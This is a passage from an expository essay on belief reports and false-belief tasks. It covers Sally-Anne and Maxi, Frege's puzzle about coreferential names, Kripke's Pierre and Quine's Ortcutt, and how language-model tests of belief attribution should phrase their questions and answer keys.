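# Belief attribution in language models when an agent does not know that two names or descriptions pick out the same thing

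## What it takes to say what someone else believes

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p", where S is a person and p is a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown" as its stock example. This report can be true even if Jack never fell, because it describes Jill's view of Jack. Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, which is a mental state directed at a proposition, or roughly what a complete statement expresses. Knowing, hoping and wanting are also propositional attitudes. An agent's epistemic state is everything the agent knows, believes and is ignorant of at a given moment. Anyone who reports an agent's belief has to get that state right, including what the agent does not know.

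People can't see what others believe, so they infer it from what others say and do. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict behaviour. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) takes the term from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

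The link between belief and action is close enough to measure. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people animations of a player searching for gems in a maze with locked doors and keys hidden in closed boxes. The player knew what was in the boxes, but the observers did not. When a player who needed a blue key walked past box 1, observers rated it very unlikely that the player believed the box held a blue key. People also use beliefs to predict actions, so someone's prediction of where the player will go next reveals which belief they have attributed to the player.

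### The false-belief task

True beliefs are a poor test of whether a child can say what someone else believes. If Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard, and it is, a child can answer correctly by pointing at the chocolate, without considering what Maxi thinks. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner therefore wrote a story about a false belief, which is retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001). Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child must then say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The correct answer is the cupboard, and the child can reach it only by considering what Maxi believes. This is the change-of-location form of the false-belief task, a test of whether someone can say what an agent thinks or will do after the facts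 have changed, or someone has hidden them, without the agent's knowledge.

The best-known version has two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the belief question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Two control questions follow. "Where is the marble really?" tests whether the child knows where the marble is now, and "Where was the marble in the beginning?" tests whether the child remembers where it was. Without these controls, a wrong answer to the belief question would be hard to interpret, because a child who had lost track of the story could also give one.

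Baron-Cohen and colleagues gave this test to 61 children, all of whom answered both control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. All 16 pointed to where the marble really was. In the second trial, the marble was in the experimenter's pocket and they pointed to the pocket, so they were not favouring one place or avoiding another. This mistake, answering a question about an agent's belief with what the answerer takes to be true, is called reality bias.

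In the unexpected-contents form of the false-belief task, a child sees a crayon box, expects crayons, opens it and finds candies. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The right answer is crayons. One variant asks children what they themselves thought was in the box before they opened it. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, an early source of the task, compared the idea that three-year-olds lack a concept with simpler explanations: that they forget the essential facts, do not grasp the ordinary expectation behind the mistake, or misunderstand the experimenter's question.

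By 1998 there were enough such experiments for Wellman and colleagues to pool 178 studies. Children went from below chance to above chance over the preschool years, across countries and across versions of the task. Three-year-olds do worse than the 50% they would get by guessing between cupboard and drawer, because they keep naming the drawer. Age, country and four features of the task together accounted for 55% of the variation in performance.

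A failure can still have more than one cause. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task is hard even for a child who understands that beliefs can be false, because the child must follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. Passing may not show an understanding of belief either. Maxi was out of the room when the chocolate moved, and Mary never lifted the lid, so anyone who keeps careful track of who saw what can pass in both stories.

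### Mara, Mr Okafor and Finch

Even someone who has not missed anything can fail to realise that two names refer to the same person. Suppose that Mara lives next door to Mr Okafor and reads a newspaper column that he writes under the name "Finch". She does not know that her neighbour is the columnist, and she believes that Finch lives abroad. This case is based on a famous one from the philosophy of language, in which Lois Lane admires Superman and works beside Clark Kent without realising that they are the same man.

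Mara can be unaware that a fact has changed. In the morning she sees Mr Okafor hide his spare key under a flowerpot, and while she is at work he moves it to the shed. If she needs the key that evening, she will look under the flowerpot. As in the story of Maxi's chocolate, the change happened in her absence, and she would have been right if she had stayed at home.

If Mara stays at home, she can watch Mr Okafor through his window all day as he types the column, prints it and seals it in an envelope. On Saturday she reads it in the paper. She has missed nothing and has spent hours looking at Finch himself, but she still believes that Finch lives abroad. If she wants to get a letter to Finch, she will send it to the newspaper rather than walk the few steps to Mr Okafor's door. "Mr Okafor" and "Finch" are coreferential, which means that they stand for the same thing. Mara lacks identity knowledge,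 which is knowing that two names or descriptions are coreferential. Most people would also reject the report "Mara believes that Mr Okafor lives abroad", although philosophers dispute whether swapping the names can make a true report false.

Another kind of ignorance is a lack of equivalence knowledge, which is knowing that two statements or measures must be true together. Mr Okafor tells Mara that his oven is at 200°C, and she believes him. She never learned how Celsius relates to Fahrenheit, so she has no opinion on whether the oven is at 392°F, though each statement follows from the other (1.8 × 200 + 32 = 392). She has not missed an event or mistaken one oven for two. With the conversion rule she could work out the Fahrenheit temperature, but arithmetic could not tell her who Finch is.

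### Why a record of what she saw is not enough

The letter to Finch matters because there is a serious proposal for how someone could pass false-belief tasks with little more than a record of sightings. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) point out that a person with no notion of toxins can avoid a good deal of poisonous food by avoiding whatever smells foul. Similarly, someone might be able to track beliefs by following something simpler. Their candidate is "registration", a relation between an individual, an object and a location. A person registers an object at a location if she last encountered it there, where encountering it is roughly having it in view. They add the rule that someone whose goal involves a particular object will act as if it were where she registers it.

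This is enough to predict where Maxi will go. He last encountered the chocolate in the cupboard, so he registers it there and will go to the cupboard. Someone who reasons this way doesn't have to represent a belief as a belief, or think about propositions at all. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that this reasoning would suffice for some of the tasks that psychologists had treated as decisive tests. They do not claim that infants or chimpanzees actually reason this way.

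The rule gives the wrong prediction for Mara. The object here is a man, whom she last encountered next door, so she registers him there. She wants to hand a letter to Finch, who is that man, so the rule predicts that she will take it next door. The record of her sightings is complete and accurate, but it has one entry for a man whom Mara takes to be two. This could be fixed by noting, for each sighting, the name under which Mara thought of him. But the record would then describe how she thinks of what she saw rather than just what she saw, and the simpler scheme was meant to do without that.

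Young children have trouble with a similar problem. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, describe an experiment by Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson in which children of four to six learned that a rubber die was also an eraser. A puppet named Heinz then watched with them as the experimenter put the die in one box and an ordinary eraser in another. Heinz could not tell by looking that the die would rub out pencil. When asked whether Heinz knew that the die was an eraser, the children mostly gave the correct answer, no. But when asked where he would go to get an eraser, they chose the die's box as often as the other one. Most children of this age pass the false-belief test. They could say what Heinz didn't know and still fail to use it when they predicted what he would do, which is a good reason to ask both what an agent knows and what the agent will do.

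Mara does not know that the man people call "Finch" is the man people call "Mr Okafor". Mentioning the names avoids a problem with saying only that she does not know that Mr Okafor is Finch. Some philosophers hold that a name contributes nothing to a belief report beyond the thing it names. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ignorance of identities* explains, believing that Mr Okafor is Finch is the same as believing that Mr Okafor is Mr Okafor, and Mara surely believes that. The wording about names does not suit every mistake about identity, since a dog that barks at a distant figure and then recognises its owner has made one and presumably has no views about names. It works for Mara, but it does not fully describe her mistake. Someone who has never heard of Finch also lacks this piece of knowledge without being confused about anybody, whereas Mara believes that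 the neighbour and the columnist are two people.

### Belief and possible worlds

Linguists and philosophers standardly define what someone believes in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Some worlds fit everything Mara believes and others do not; if she has no view on whether it will rain tomorrow, rainy and dry worlds both fit. On Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* sets out, S believes p if and only if p is true in every world compatible with S's beliefs. In symbols, if Bel(S, w) is the set of worlds compatible with what S believes in world w, then S believes p in w if and only if p(w′) = 1 for all w′ ∈ Bel(S, w), where 1 stands for "true". Stephenson (2009), in *Topics in Linguistic Theory*, shows why p must be true in every such world: if one rainy world were enough, Sue would count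 as thinking that it is raining merely because she had not ruled rain out. Nor can the rule be that Bel(S, w) contains all the rainy worlds and no others, since Sue would then have to leave open every rainy possibility, including those in which pink unicorns have taken over the earth. The account assumes little about how the mind works. In their lecture notes on meaning, von Fintel and Heim treat the believer's mind as a black box that only sorts worlds into those that might be the actual one and those that could not be.

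The formula can handle Mara's false belief about the spare key. The key is under the flowerpot in every world compatible with her beliefs, and the actual world is not one of those worlds. Her beliefs about Finch are harder to handle. Von Fintel and Heim assume that a proper name picks out the same individual in every world. If so, since Finch and Mr Okafor are the same man, there is no world where Finch lives abroad and Mr Okafor lives next door. The set of worlds compatible with Mara's beliefs is then empty. Any statement is true in every member of an empty set, so the formula implies that she believes everything. The formula's mistake about the oven is less obvious. "200°C" and "392°F" are true of the oven in exactly the same worlds, so anyone who believes one statement counts as believing the other.

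### Putting the question to a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and the term also covers chat and reasoning systems built on such networks. To test one, researchers give it the story as text, add a question such as "Where will Maxi look?", and compare its reply with an answer key, which lists the answers they count as correct. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one such test in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief stories, so that the model could not rely on published ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

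A story about Mara has to state both that Mr Okafor is Finch and that Mara doesn't know it, so the model must also avoid attributing to her a fact that is in its own input. Do language models succeed at this when an agent does not know that two names refer to the same thing, or that two statements are equivalent? And when a model answers correctly about Maxi, has it represented what he knows and believes, or only tracked where he last saw the chocolate?

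## Whether two names for one thing can be exchanged in a belief report

Most people accept the report "Mara believes that Finch lives abroad" but reject it when "Mr Okafor" replaces "Finch". Yet an ordinary rule of logic allows the replacement, since both names refer to the same person. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what is wrong with this inference, and some think it is valid.

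### The substitution argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. a is b.
2. S believes that a is F.
3. So S believes that b is F.

The step to line 3 substitutes one expression for another that refers to the same thing. Most sentences allow this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives an example: Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles two continents, so Constantinople does too.

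The argument causes problems when the sentence is about someone's beliefs. Ancient stargazers called the planet Venus "Hesperus" when it shone in the evening and "Phosphorus" when it shone in the morning, and at first they did not realise that the two were the same planet. Let F be "is Hesperus". A stargazer of that time surely believed that Hesperus is Hesperus. By the argument, she also believed that Phosphorus is Hesperus, which astronomers had not yet discovered.

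Lois Lane's case has the same form. She believes that Superman can fly, and Superman is Clark Kent, so she believes that Clark Kent can fly. Her not knowing that Superman is Clark Kent does not block the argument, because line 1 requires only that he is. Her ignorance explains why she would never draw the conclusion herself, but the names are exchanged by the person reporting her belief, who knows who Superman is. The rule even implies that she is not ignorant, because she realises that Superman is Superman, and so by substitution she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

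The conclusion sounds false, and there is also an argument that it is false. The argument relies on the disquotational principle from Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), according to which normal English speakers who sincerely assent to a sentence after thinking about it believe what it expresses. Lois assents to "Clark Kent cannot fly", so she believes that he cannot. If substitution were valid, she would also believe that he can. She would then believe a proposition and its negation, which is irrational. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lois does not seem irrational. She lacks information that she could not get just by thinking harder.

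Nobody in this debate denies that if x and y are one object, then x has every property that y has. The dispute is about how a name functions after "believes that".

### Frege, Quine and Russell

Gottlob Frege, the German logician whose 1892 essay began the modern discussion, accepted both premises and denied that the conclusion follows. He held that a name has two kinds of meaning. Its reference is the thing it stands for. Its sense is a way of thinking of that thing, and the sense determines the reference. "Finch" and "Mr Okafor" have the same reference, but Mara thinks of Finch as the writer of the Saturday column and of Mr Okafor as the man next door. A sentence also has a sense, which is a proposition, and a reference, which is its truth value.

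That alone does not solve the problem, because Frege also held that the reference of a whole depends only on the references of its parts. "Finch lives abroad" and "Mr Okafor lives abroad" are both false, so for Frege they have the same reference, and it should make no difference which of them follows "Mara believes that". Frege answered that "believes that" changes what the following words refer to, so that they refer to their ordinary senses. "Finch" stands for a man in "Finch is Mr Okafor", but for a way of thinking of him in "Mara believes that Finch lives abroad". On this account, the argument for exchanging the names fails because it uses "Finch" for two different things, as an argument might use "bank" for both a river bank and a savings bank.

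Donald Davidson found it incredible that familiar words should change their meaning or reference merely because they appear in a report of what someone thinks or says. Pronouns illustrate the problem. In "Galileo thought that the Earth moves, and it does move", "it" plainly refers to the planet, but its antecedent is "the Earth", which on Frege's account refers there to a sense. Williamson raises another difficulty in *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles*. Suppose he tells you, "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955." The sense of "I" is presumably the special way in which each person thinks of himself or herself, and when you think in that way, you think of yourself. So Frege's account, applied directly, implies that the remark attributes to you a false belief about your own birthday, and no English speaker can hear it that way. A follower of Frege can reply that the remark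 attributes some other, suitably related thought. Williamson answers that a theory should never have come near the absurd reading in the first place.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that names in belief reports are in a similar position to names inside quotation marks. The sentence "'Istanbul' has eight letters" becomes false if "Constantinople" replaces "Istanbul", because the quoted word does not stand for a city. Quine called a position in a sentence opaque if substitution there seems able to turn a truth into a falsehood, and a position where it cannot is called transparent. He also allowed a reading of belief reports that permits exchange, which his case of a man called Ortcutt illustrates. He suggested that belief might be treated as a relation to a sentence, so that Mara "believes-true" the sentence "Finch lives abroad".

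The obvious objection is that a Czech who knows no English can believe that Finch lives abroad. Quine anticipated this, writing that even a mouse's fear of the cat might count as fearing-true an English sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves unclear what it means to believe-true a sentence one does not understand. Another of Quine's examples has had more lasting influence. The painter Barbarelli was nicknamed Giorgione, roughly "big George", and "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true. "Barbarelli is so-called because of his size" is false, although both names refer to the painter in the normal way, because exchanging the names also changes what "so" refers to. Several later theories hold that belief reports contain a hidden element that works something like this "so".

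Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions offers a different way to block the step. He analysed "the F is G" as the claim that exactly one thing is F and that it is G. If a name abbreviates a description, as Russell thought ordinary names do, then "Finch is Mr Okafor" means roughly that exactly one person writes the Saturday column, exactly one person lives next door to Mara, and they are the same person. That is no longer a statement of the form "a is b", so the rule does not apply to it. Mara believes that the one person who writes the column lives abroad, but she does not believe that the one man who lives next door to her lives abroad.

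Kripke's objection to this applies equally to Frege, if senses are descriptions. Most people who use the name "Cicero" could say only that he was a famous Roman orator. If they had also picked up his other name, "Tully", they would probably say the same of Tully. But the same description can fit different people, and many would describe both Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann as a leading physicist. So someone who describes Cicero and Tully identically can still wonder whether they were one orator or two, and a difference in description can't be what makes such ignorance possible.

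Defenders have looked for senses that do not depend on knowing anyone's famous deeds. Graeme Forbes proposed that a person keeps information about each supposed individual in a separate mental file, and that the sense of a name is "the subject of this file". Someone who knows only that Cicero was an orator and that Tully was an orator still has two files. Critics reply that the file then does not help determine what the name refers to, since a file is about Cicero only because its contents come from him. They may be right about reference, but having two files for one man still explains well why the speaker does not know that Cicero is Tully.

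### Rigid names in a space of possible worlds

Kripke had earlier argued that a name picks out the same individual in every possible world, and he called such names rigid. If someone supposes that Jupiter had never formed, the supposition is about Jupiter itself, not about whatever might have been the largest planet. Most descriptions are not rigid. If Jones's favourite number is 2, "Jones's favourite number is even" is true but not necessary, because Jones might have preferred 7. "The smallest prime" is an exception because it picks out 2 in every possible world, so the smallest prime is necessarily even.

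If names are rigid and belief is defined as Hintikka defines it, two names for the same thing can always be exchanged in a belief report. Suppose that a is b and that both names are rigid. The names then pick out the same individual in every world, so "a is F" and "b is F" are true in exactly the same worlds. If S believes that a is F, then "a is F" is true in every world compatible with S's beliefs. So "b is F" is true in all those worlds too, and S believes that b is F. The proof works no matter which worlds those are, so no fact about Mara's ignorance could block it. It would fail for "the writer of the Saturday column", which picks out different people in different worlds.

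Kripke held that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a necessary truth, but that people needed evidence to learn it. He also considered a mixed view, on which names can be exchanged after "it is necessary that" but not after "believes that". The possible-worlds definition rules out this view because it uses the same worlds to describe both necessity and belief.

David Chalmers has proposed a repair that gives each name two functions. One is rigid and governs talk of what might have been. The other governs talk of belief and ranges over "scenarios", which are roughly complete accounts of how things could turn out to be. In the scenarios that Mara takes seriously, "Finch" picks out one man and "Mr Okafor" another. Chalmers suggests that whom a name picks out is fixed by a description such as "the person this name refers to in the mouths of those from whom I acquired it". Kripke's example of the orators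 is not an objection to this, since anyone who has picked up a name can think of its bearer in this way. The drawback is that belief no longer depends only on the worlds in Hintikka's definition.

### Salmon and Soames: true but misleading

If the arguments against senses succeed, a natural response is to return to the view that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, which philosophers credit to John Stuart Mill. Russell insisted in a 1904 letter to Frege that Mont Blanc itself, "in spite of all its snowfields", is part of what people assert when they state its height. Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames defended this direct-reference view in the 1980s and accepted its consequence for belief reports. On their view, "Finch lives abroad" and "Mr Okafor lives abroad" express the same proposition, made up of a man and the property of living abroad. Mara believes that proposition,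 so she believes that Mr Okafor lives abroad, and the substitution argument is sound.

Salmon's theory also has a place for her confusion. Behind the two-place relation between a believer and a proposition, he finds a three-place relation, which he writes BEL:

A believes the proposition p if and only if A grasps p in some way w such that BEL(A, p, w).

Mara grasps the proposition in the way that goes with "Finch lives abroad", and accepts it. She also grasps it in the way that goes with "Mr Okafor lives abroad", and rejects it. Accepting it in one way is enough for belief, so the report is true. On this account, she believes both that he lives abroad and that he does not, but her reasoning is not at fault, because she holds the two beliefs under different ways of grasping.

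According to Salmon, the report sounds false because it suggests, falsely, that Mara would agree if someone said to her "Mr Okafor lives abroad". Students of logic make a similar mistake when they hear that some of the guests left and call "all the guests left" false. They treat the suggestion that others stayed as part of what "some left" means. In a later version by Soames, the misleading suggestion includes a description of Mr Okafor, so the speaker conveys that Mara believes that Mr Okafor, the man next door, lives abroad.

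Williamson finds a weakness in this explanation. "The professor is sober this morning" suggests that the professor is often drunk. Someone who knows that the suggestion is unfair will avoid the sentence, but will not say that the professor is not sober this morning. People do, however, call the report about Mara false and assert its negation. Gray, in *Cognitive Significance*, adds that even philosophers, who are practised in separating what a sentence means from what it suggests, often say that they cannot detect the truth the report supposedly expresses. A friend who learns that Finch is Mr Okafor, and knows that Mara has not, still rejects the report.

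So the direct-reference theory must hold that ordinary speakers are making a mistake, and its defenders have tried to explain it. Jennifer Saul pointed out that people resist exchanging names even in sentences that aren't about anyone's mental state. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth and Superman came out" sounds true, but it stops sounding true if one name is replaced with the other. David Braun and Saul compare this with the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took into the Ark. Most people answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's, because the question draws their attention elsewhere. On this view, people store information under each name separately and fail to use their knowledge that both names refer to the same thing.

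That explanation fits a hurried reader better than a writer who chooses names with care. The historian Orlando Figes wrote of Shostakovich's ties to the traditions of St Petersburg, "even if he was forced to live in Leningrad", which makes sense only to a reader who knows that these are one city. Still, the theory is a serious option in the current debate. Williamson rejects Salmon's explanation but keeps his conclusion. He argues that, read strictly, reports that differ only in which of the two names they use have the same truth value, and that philosophers need a better account of the error of thinking otherwise. Gray describes Mill's view of names as the background for most contemporary work on the subject.

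The theory also has to explain what people do. Lex Luthor believes that if Superman is nearby, he should hide. He sees Clark Kent walk in and doesn't hide. On Salmon's account, Lex now believes that Superman is nearby, and has apparently failed to put two simple beliefs together. Braun replies that people can be expected to draw such inferences only when they grasp the shared proposition in matching ways, and Lex does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply has "a whiff of the ad hoc". But the reply predicts Lex's behavior correctly because it takes into account how he grasps the propositions he believes. If we considered only which propositions he believes, we would wrongly predict that he hides.

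### Crimmins and Perry: what the speaker leaves unsaid

Another group of theories keeps both Mill's view of names and ordinary speakers' verdicts. *The Prince and the Phone Booth* (Crimmins and Perry, 1989) opens with a case from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*. Miles Hendon meets a boy in rags who is really Prince Edward, and does not bow. A reader of the novel might explain this by saying that Miles did not believe that he, the boy, was of royal blood. The same reader might add that Miles, like everyone else in England, believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry want both remarks to be true, although they concern the same boy and the same proposition.

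They start with beliefs, which they treat as particular things in a person's head that belong to that person the way a headache does. A belief about an individual contains a "notion" of that individual, which groups everything the person takes to be about the same thing. A notion is of Edward because Edward played the right part in its origin. Miles has two notions of him, an old one from the news of the prince's birth and a new one from the street. A person can later link or merge two notions, and Miles merges his near the end of the novel.

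Their proposal is that a belief report is about the believer's notions as well as the proposition, though no word in it stands for them. Weather reports work similarly. "It is raining" contains no word for a place, yet the speaker claims that it is raining somewhere in particular. In simplified form, a report that agent a believes p at time t is true if and only if

∃b [B(a, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ b involves the notions the speaker has in mind],

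where B(a, b, t) means that b is one of a's beliefs at t. Changing a name can change which notion the speaker has in mind, even though the name does not stand for the notion. Their comparison is with a telephone call between Palo Alto, where it is morning, and London, where it is evening. "It's exactly 11 A.M." is about the time in Palo Alto, and "It's exactly 8 P.M." is about the time in London, though neither sentence mentions a city. In the same way "Finch" directs attention to Mara's notion of the columnist, and "Mr Okafor" to her notion of the neighbour.

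Williamson calls theories of this kind ad hoc, because we normally report beliefs with no interest in how the believer thinks of the thing. When we report what an animal without language believes about the shrub it eats, it makes no difference which of our words for the shrub we use. He argues that it would be odd if languages had a special mechanism just for puzzle cases. Crimmins and Perry's account already implies a reply, which is that the mechanism is not special. Speakers also leave out places when they talk about rain, and frames of reference when they talk about velocity, and hearers supply them. Their account also covers speakers who know little about the believer's mind. Such a speaker's report can be about a condition, for instance that Miles has some normal notion of the prince, without picking out a notion directly.

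That seems a fair defence against the charge of special pleading, but the theory has a drawback, which its proponents acknowledge. The same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another, so even the inference from "A believes that S" to "A believes that S" can fail if the conversation has moved on between the two.

### Pierre and Paderewski

Up to this point it has looked as if exchanging names causes the trouble. Kripke built two cases to show that it may not.

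Pierre grows up in France, speaks only French, and hears wonderful things about a distant city he calls "Londres". He sincerely says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly part of London. Nobody there speaks French, so he learns English directly from his neighbours and calls the place where he lives "London". He does not realise that it is Londres. He assents to "London is not pretty" without taking back anything he said in French.

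The disquotational principle and Kripke's principle of translation are enough to produce a paradox. The French version of the disquotational principle yields "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie". Under the principle of translation, a translation of a true sentence is also true, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. But the disquotational principle applied to his English yields that he believes that London is not pretty. The argument replaces "Londres" with "London" because that is the standard translation, not because the two names stand for the same city.

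Kripke tries each way out:

- **Discount the French.** Then Pierre has given up his old belief, although he insists that he has not changed his mind about anything.
- **Discount the English.** Then Pierre lacks a belief that all his neighbours have, on the same evidence and in the same words. If an electric shock wiped out his French past, he would be just like them, and a loss of memory can hardly give someone a new belief.
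- **Discount both.** This combines the two difficulties.
- **Accept both.** Then Pierre contradicts himself. But he may be a leading logician, and logic will never reveal the mistake to him.

A variation of the case shows that Pierre cannot logically combine the beliefs he holds under the two names. Suppose that in France he had said only that if New York is pretty, Londres is pretty too. Now he believes that London is not pretty. Our ordinary way of reporting beliefs gives him both premises for concluding that New York is not pretty, yet he would be making a logical error if he drew that conclusion. Attaching the same description to both names need not show him that they name one city. Pierre may think of both London and Londres as the capital of England, containing Buckingham Palace, and suppose that "England" and "Angleterre" name different countries.

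The case of Paderewski needs only one language and one name. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Peter hears a pianist called Paderewski and concludes that he has musical talent. Later, someone points out Paderewski, the Polish prime minister. Peter doesn't realize that this is the same man, and because he thinks no politician is musical, he concludes that the prime minister has no musical talent. Does Peter believe that Paderewski has musical talent? He would say "yes" about the pianist and "no" about the politician, using the same name for both.

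Kripke concludes that philosophers were too quick to blame substitution for Lois's apparent contradiction, since the same absurdity arises without it. He offers no solution, but each existing theory already implies one. Followers of Frege distinguish "Paderewski the pianist" from "Paderewski the statesman" and ask which the questioner means. Salmon accepts both reports, since each is true under some way of grasping the proposition. Crimmins and Perry reject the disquotational principle as a general rule, because "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true when the conversation is about the stories he heard in France and false when it is about his new home. Kit Fine accepts each report about Peter on its own but not the two joined with "and", because a speaker who joins them uses "Paderewski" as a name for one man throughout, and Peter does not.

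Kripke grants that we can describe Pierre's situation completely. Pierre assents to one sentence and not to the other, and he does not know that the two names stand for one city. Kripke insists that this description still does not settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. For anyone writing test questions, this point matters more than any of the answers above, because people can agree on the facts about Pierre and still disagree about how to report his belief.

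### The woman in the phone booth

In 1983, Mark Richard devised a case that uses belief reports people readily accept to argue for one they reject. A man is talking to a woman on the telephone while looking out of his window at a woman in a phone booth across the street. He does not realise that they are the same woman. When he sees a runaway steamroller heading for the booth, he waves frantically but says nothing into the phone.

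The man would say to himself, "I believe that she is in danger," but on the phone he would deny "I believe that you are in danger." Richard argues that this denial is mistaken. The woman notices a man waving at her and says into the phone, truly, "The man watching me believes that I am in danger." The man agrees, saying, "The man watching you believes that you are in danger." What he says is also true, since he is agreeing with a truth. But he is the man watching her, so if we replace "the man watching you" with "I", the result, "I believe that you are in danger," must also be true when he says it.

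The exchange here takes place outside the "that" clause, in the part of the sentence that identifies the believer, where few people expect it to cause trouble. Salmon and Soames welcome the result, since their theory predicts surprising truths of this kind. Crimmins and Perry resist it. They argue that in "I believe that you are in danger", the word "I" directs attention to the notion connected with the speaker's own use of "you", here his notion of the woman on the line, while "the man watching you" directs attention to the notion behind the waving. This view also has a serious drawback, since it means that even the name of the believer cannot always be exchanged. A follower of Frege can reply instead that the woman's report does not describe how the man thinks of her, and that the argument switches from a reading that does to one that does not.

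None of them disagrees about what the man does. He waves at the booth and gives no warning down the line.

### What an answer key can take for granted

Suppose a test follows Mara's story with the question "Does Mara believe that Mr Okafor lives abroad?", and the answer key has "no". Frege, Quine and Russell would accept that key, but Salmon, Soames and Williamson would reject it. If a language model answered "yes", we couldn't tell from its mark alone whether it had lost track of what Mara doesn't know or was giving the answer that a large body of philosophical work supports.

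A test's answer key could be taken to record what ordinary speakers accept, leaving open whether the report is true. Gray draws this distinction by calling reports "acceptable" or "unacceptable" instead of true or false. This is reasonable, but acceptability depends on the conversation. "Pierre thinks that London is pretty" sounds fine in a list of his opinions about capital cities but odd in an account of how he likes his new home. The report about Mara also depends on context. If Mr Okafor's editor tells him, "Your neighbour reads you every week, and she believes that you live abroad", the remark sounds true. If the answer key says "no", the story therefore needs to make clear which way of thinking about the person or place the question concerns.

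Questions about action avoid most of this. Take Mara's letter to Finch: will she knock next door to deliver it? Every theory that has something to say about her behaviour gives the same answer, though for different reasons:

| Theory | "Mara believes that Mr Okafor lives abroad" | Why she does not knock next door to find Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | False | The sense under which she wants to reach him differs from the sense under which she knows his address |
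| Russell | False | She does not believe that the writer of the column is the man next door |
| Salmon and Soames | True but misleading | The way she grasps where he lives does not match the way she grasps her aim |
| Crimmins and Perry | False in most conversations, true in some | Her aim and her knowledge of the address involve different notions of him |

The table omits the possible-worlds definition with rigid names because it implies that Mara believes everything, which gives no usable prediction. Crimmins and Perry note that when it is unclear which notion a belief report is about, ordinary speakers may stop reporting beliefs and talk instead about what the person would say or do. So a question about what Mara would assent to is also safe, provided that she speaks the language. If someone asks her "Does Mr Okafor live abroad?", she will say no, and Salmon predicts this as firmly as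 Frege does.

The question has to include Mara's purpose, since she might call next door for other reasons. It also has to be worded carefully, because some descriptions of action raise the same dispute about exchanging names. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "Lex fears Superman" resists the exchange of names just as belief reports do. The phrase "is looking for" behaves the same way, so "Is Mara looking for Mr Okafor?" is no better than the question about her belief. The answer to "Which address will she write on the envelope?" can be marked right or wrong on both Frege's view and Salmon's.

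## Descriptions that belong to the speaker and descriptions that belong to the believer

Descriptions cause trouble in belief reports, just as names do. People mostly pick things out with descriptions, such as "my neighbour" or "the man at the bar", and a description inside a belief report can come from either the speaker or the believer. The speaker may be using it to make clear which thing the belief is about, even if the believer has never thought of the thing that way. Philosophers call this the de re reading, from the Latin for "about the thing". On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), the description is part of what the believer believes.

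### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

The standard case comes from Quine's *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956). Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and takes him for a spy. He also knows vaguely of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Both are Bernard J. Ortcutt, but Ralph does not know that. Suppose a police officer who has been following Ortcutt tells a colleague:

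Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy.

If the officer uses "the man at the beach" to tell her colleague which man she means, the report is true, because Ralph does suspect that man. If she uses it to convey how Ralph thinks of his suspect, the report is false, because Ralph would say that the man at the beach is not a spy.

Can we then say of Ortcutt himself, however we describe him, that Ralph believes him to be a spy? Quine saw a problem with either answer. If we can, Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy while sincerely denying the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". If we can't, and such reports hold only under one description or another, they no longer connect Ralph with any man. Quine thought we need that connection. Ralph, like most people, believes that there are spies, but that is very different from believing of a particular person that he is a spy, and only the second belief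 would give the police a reason to talk to Ralph.

Quine distinguished two kinds of belief relation. One holds between Ralph and a proposition, and the words for the proposition are opaque. The other holds between Ralph, a man and a property. In this second sense, Ralph believes being a spy *of* Ortcutt, and that remains true whatever we call Ortcutt. Ralph also believes *not* being a spy of Ortcutt, since he thinks the man at the beach is innocent. Quine accepted both statements but, because Ralph has made no mistake in logic, refused to merge them into a single belief about Ortcutt that he both is and is not a spy.

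Quine also thought that one could generally infer the second kind of report from the first, a step he called exportation. That seems too permissive. Anyone who thinks there are spies, and that no two are exactly the same height, believes that the shortest spy is a spy. Exportation would turn this into a belief about a particular person, although the believer has no suspect.

### The two logical forms

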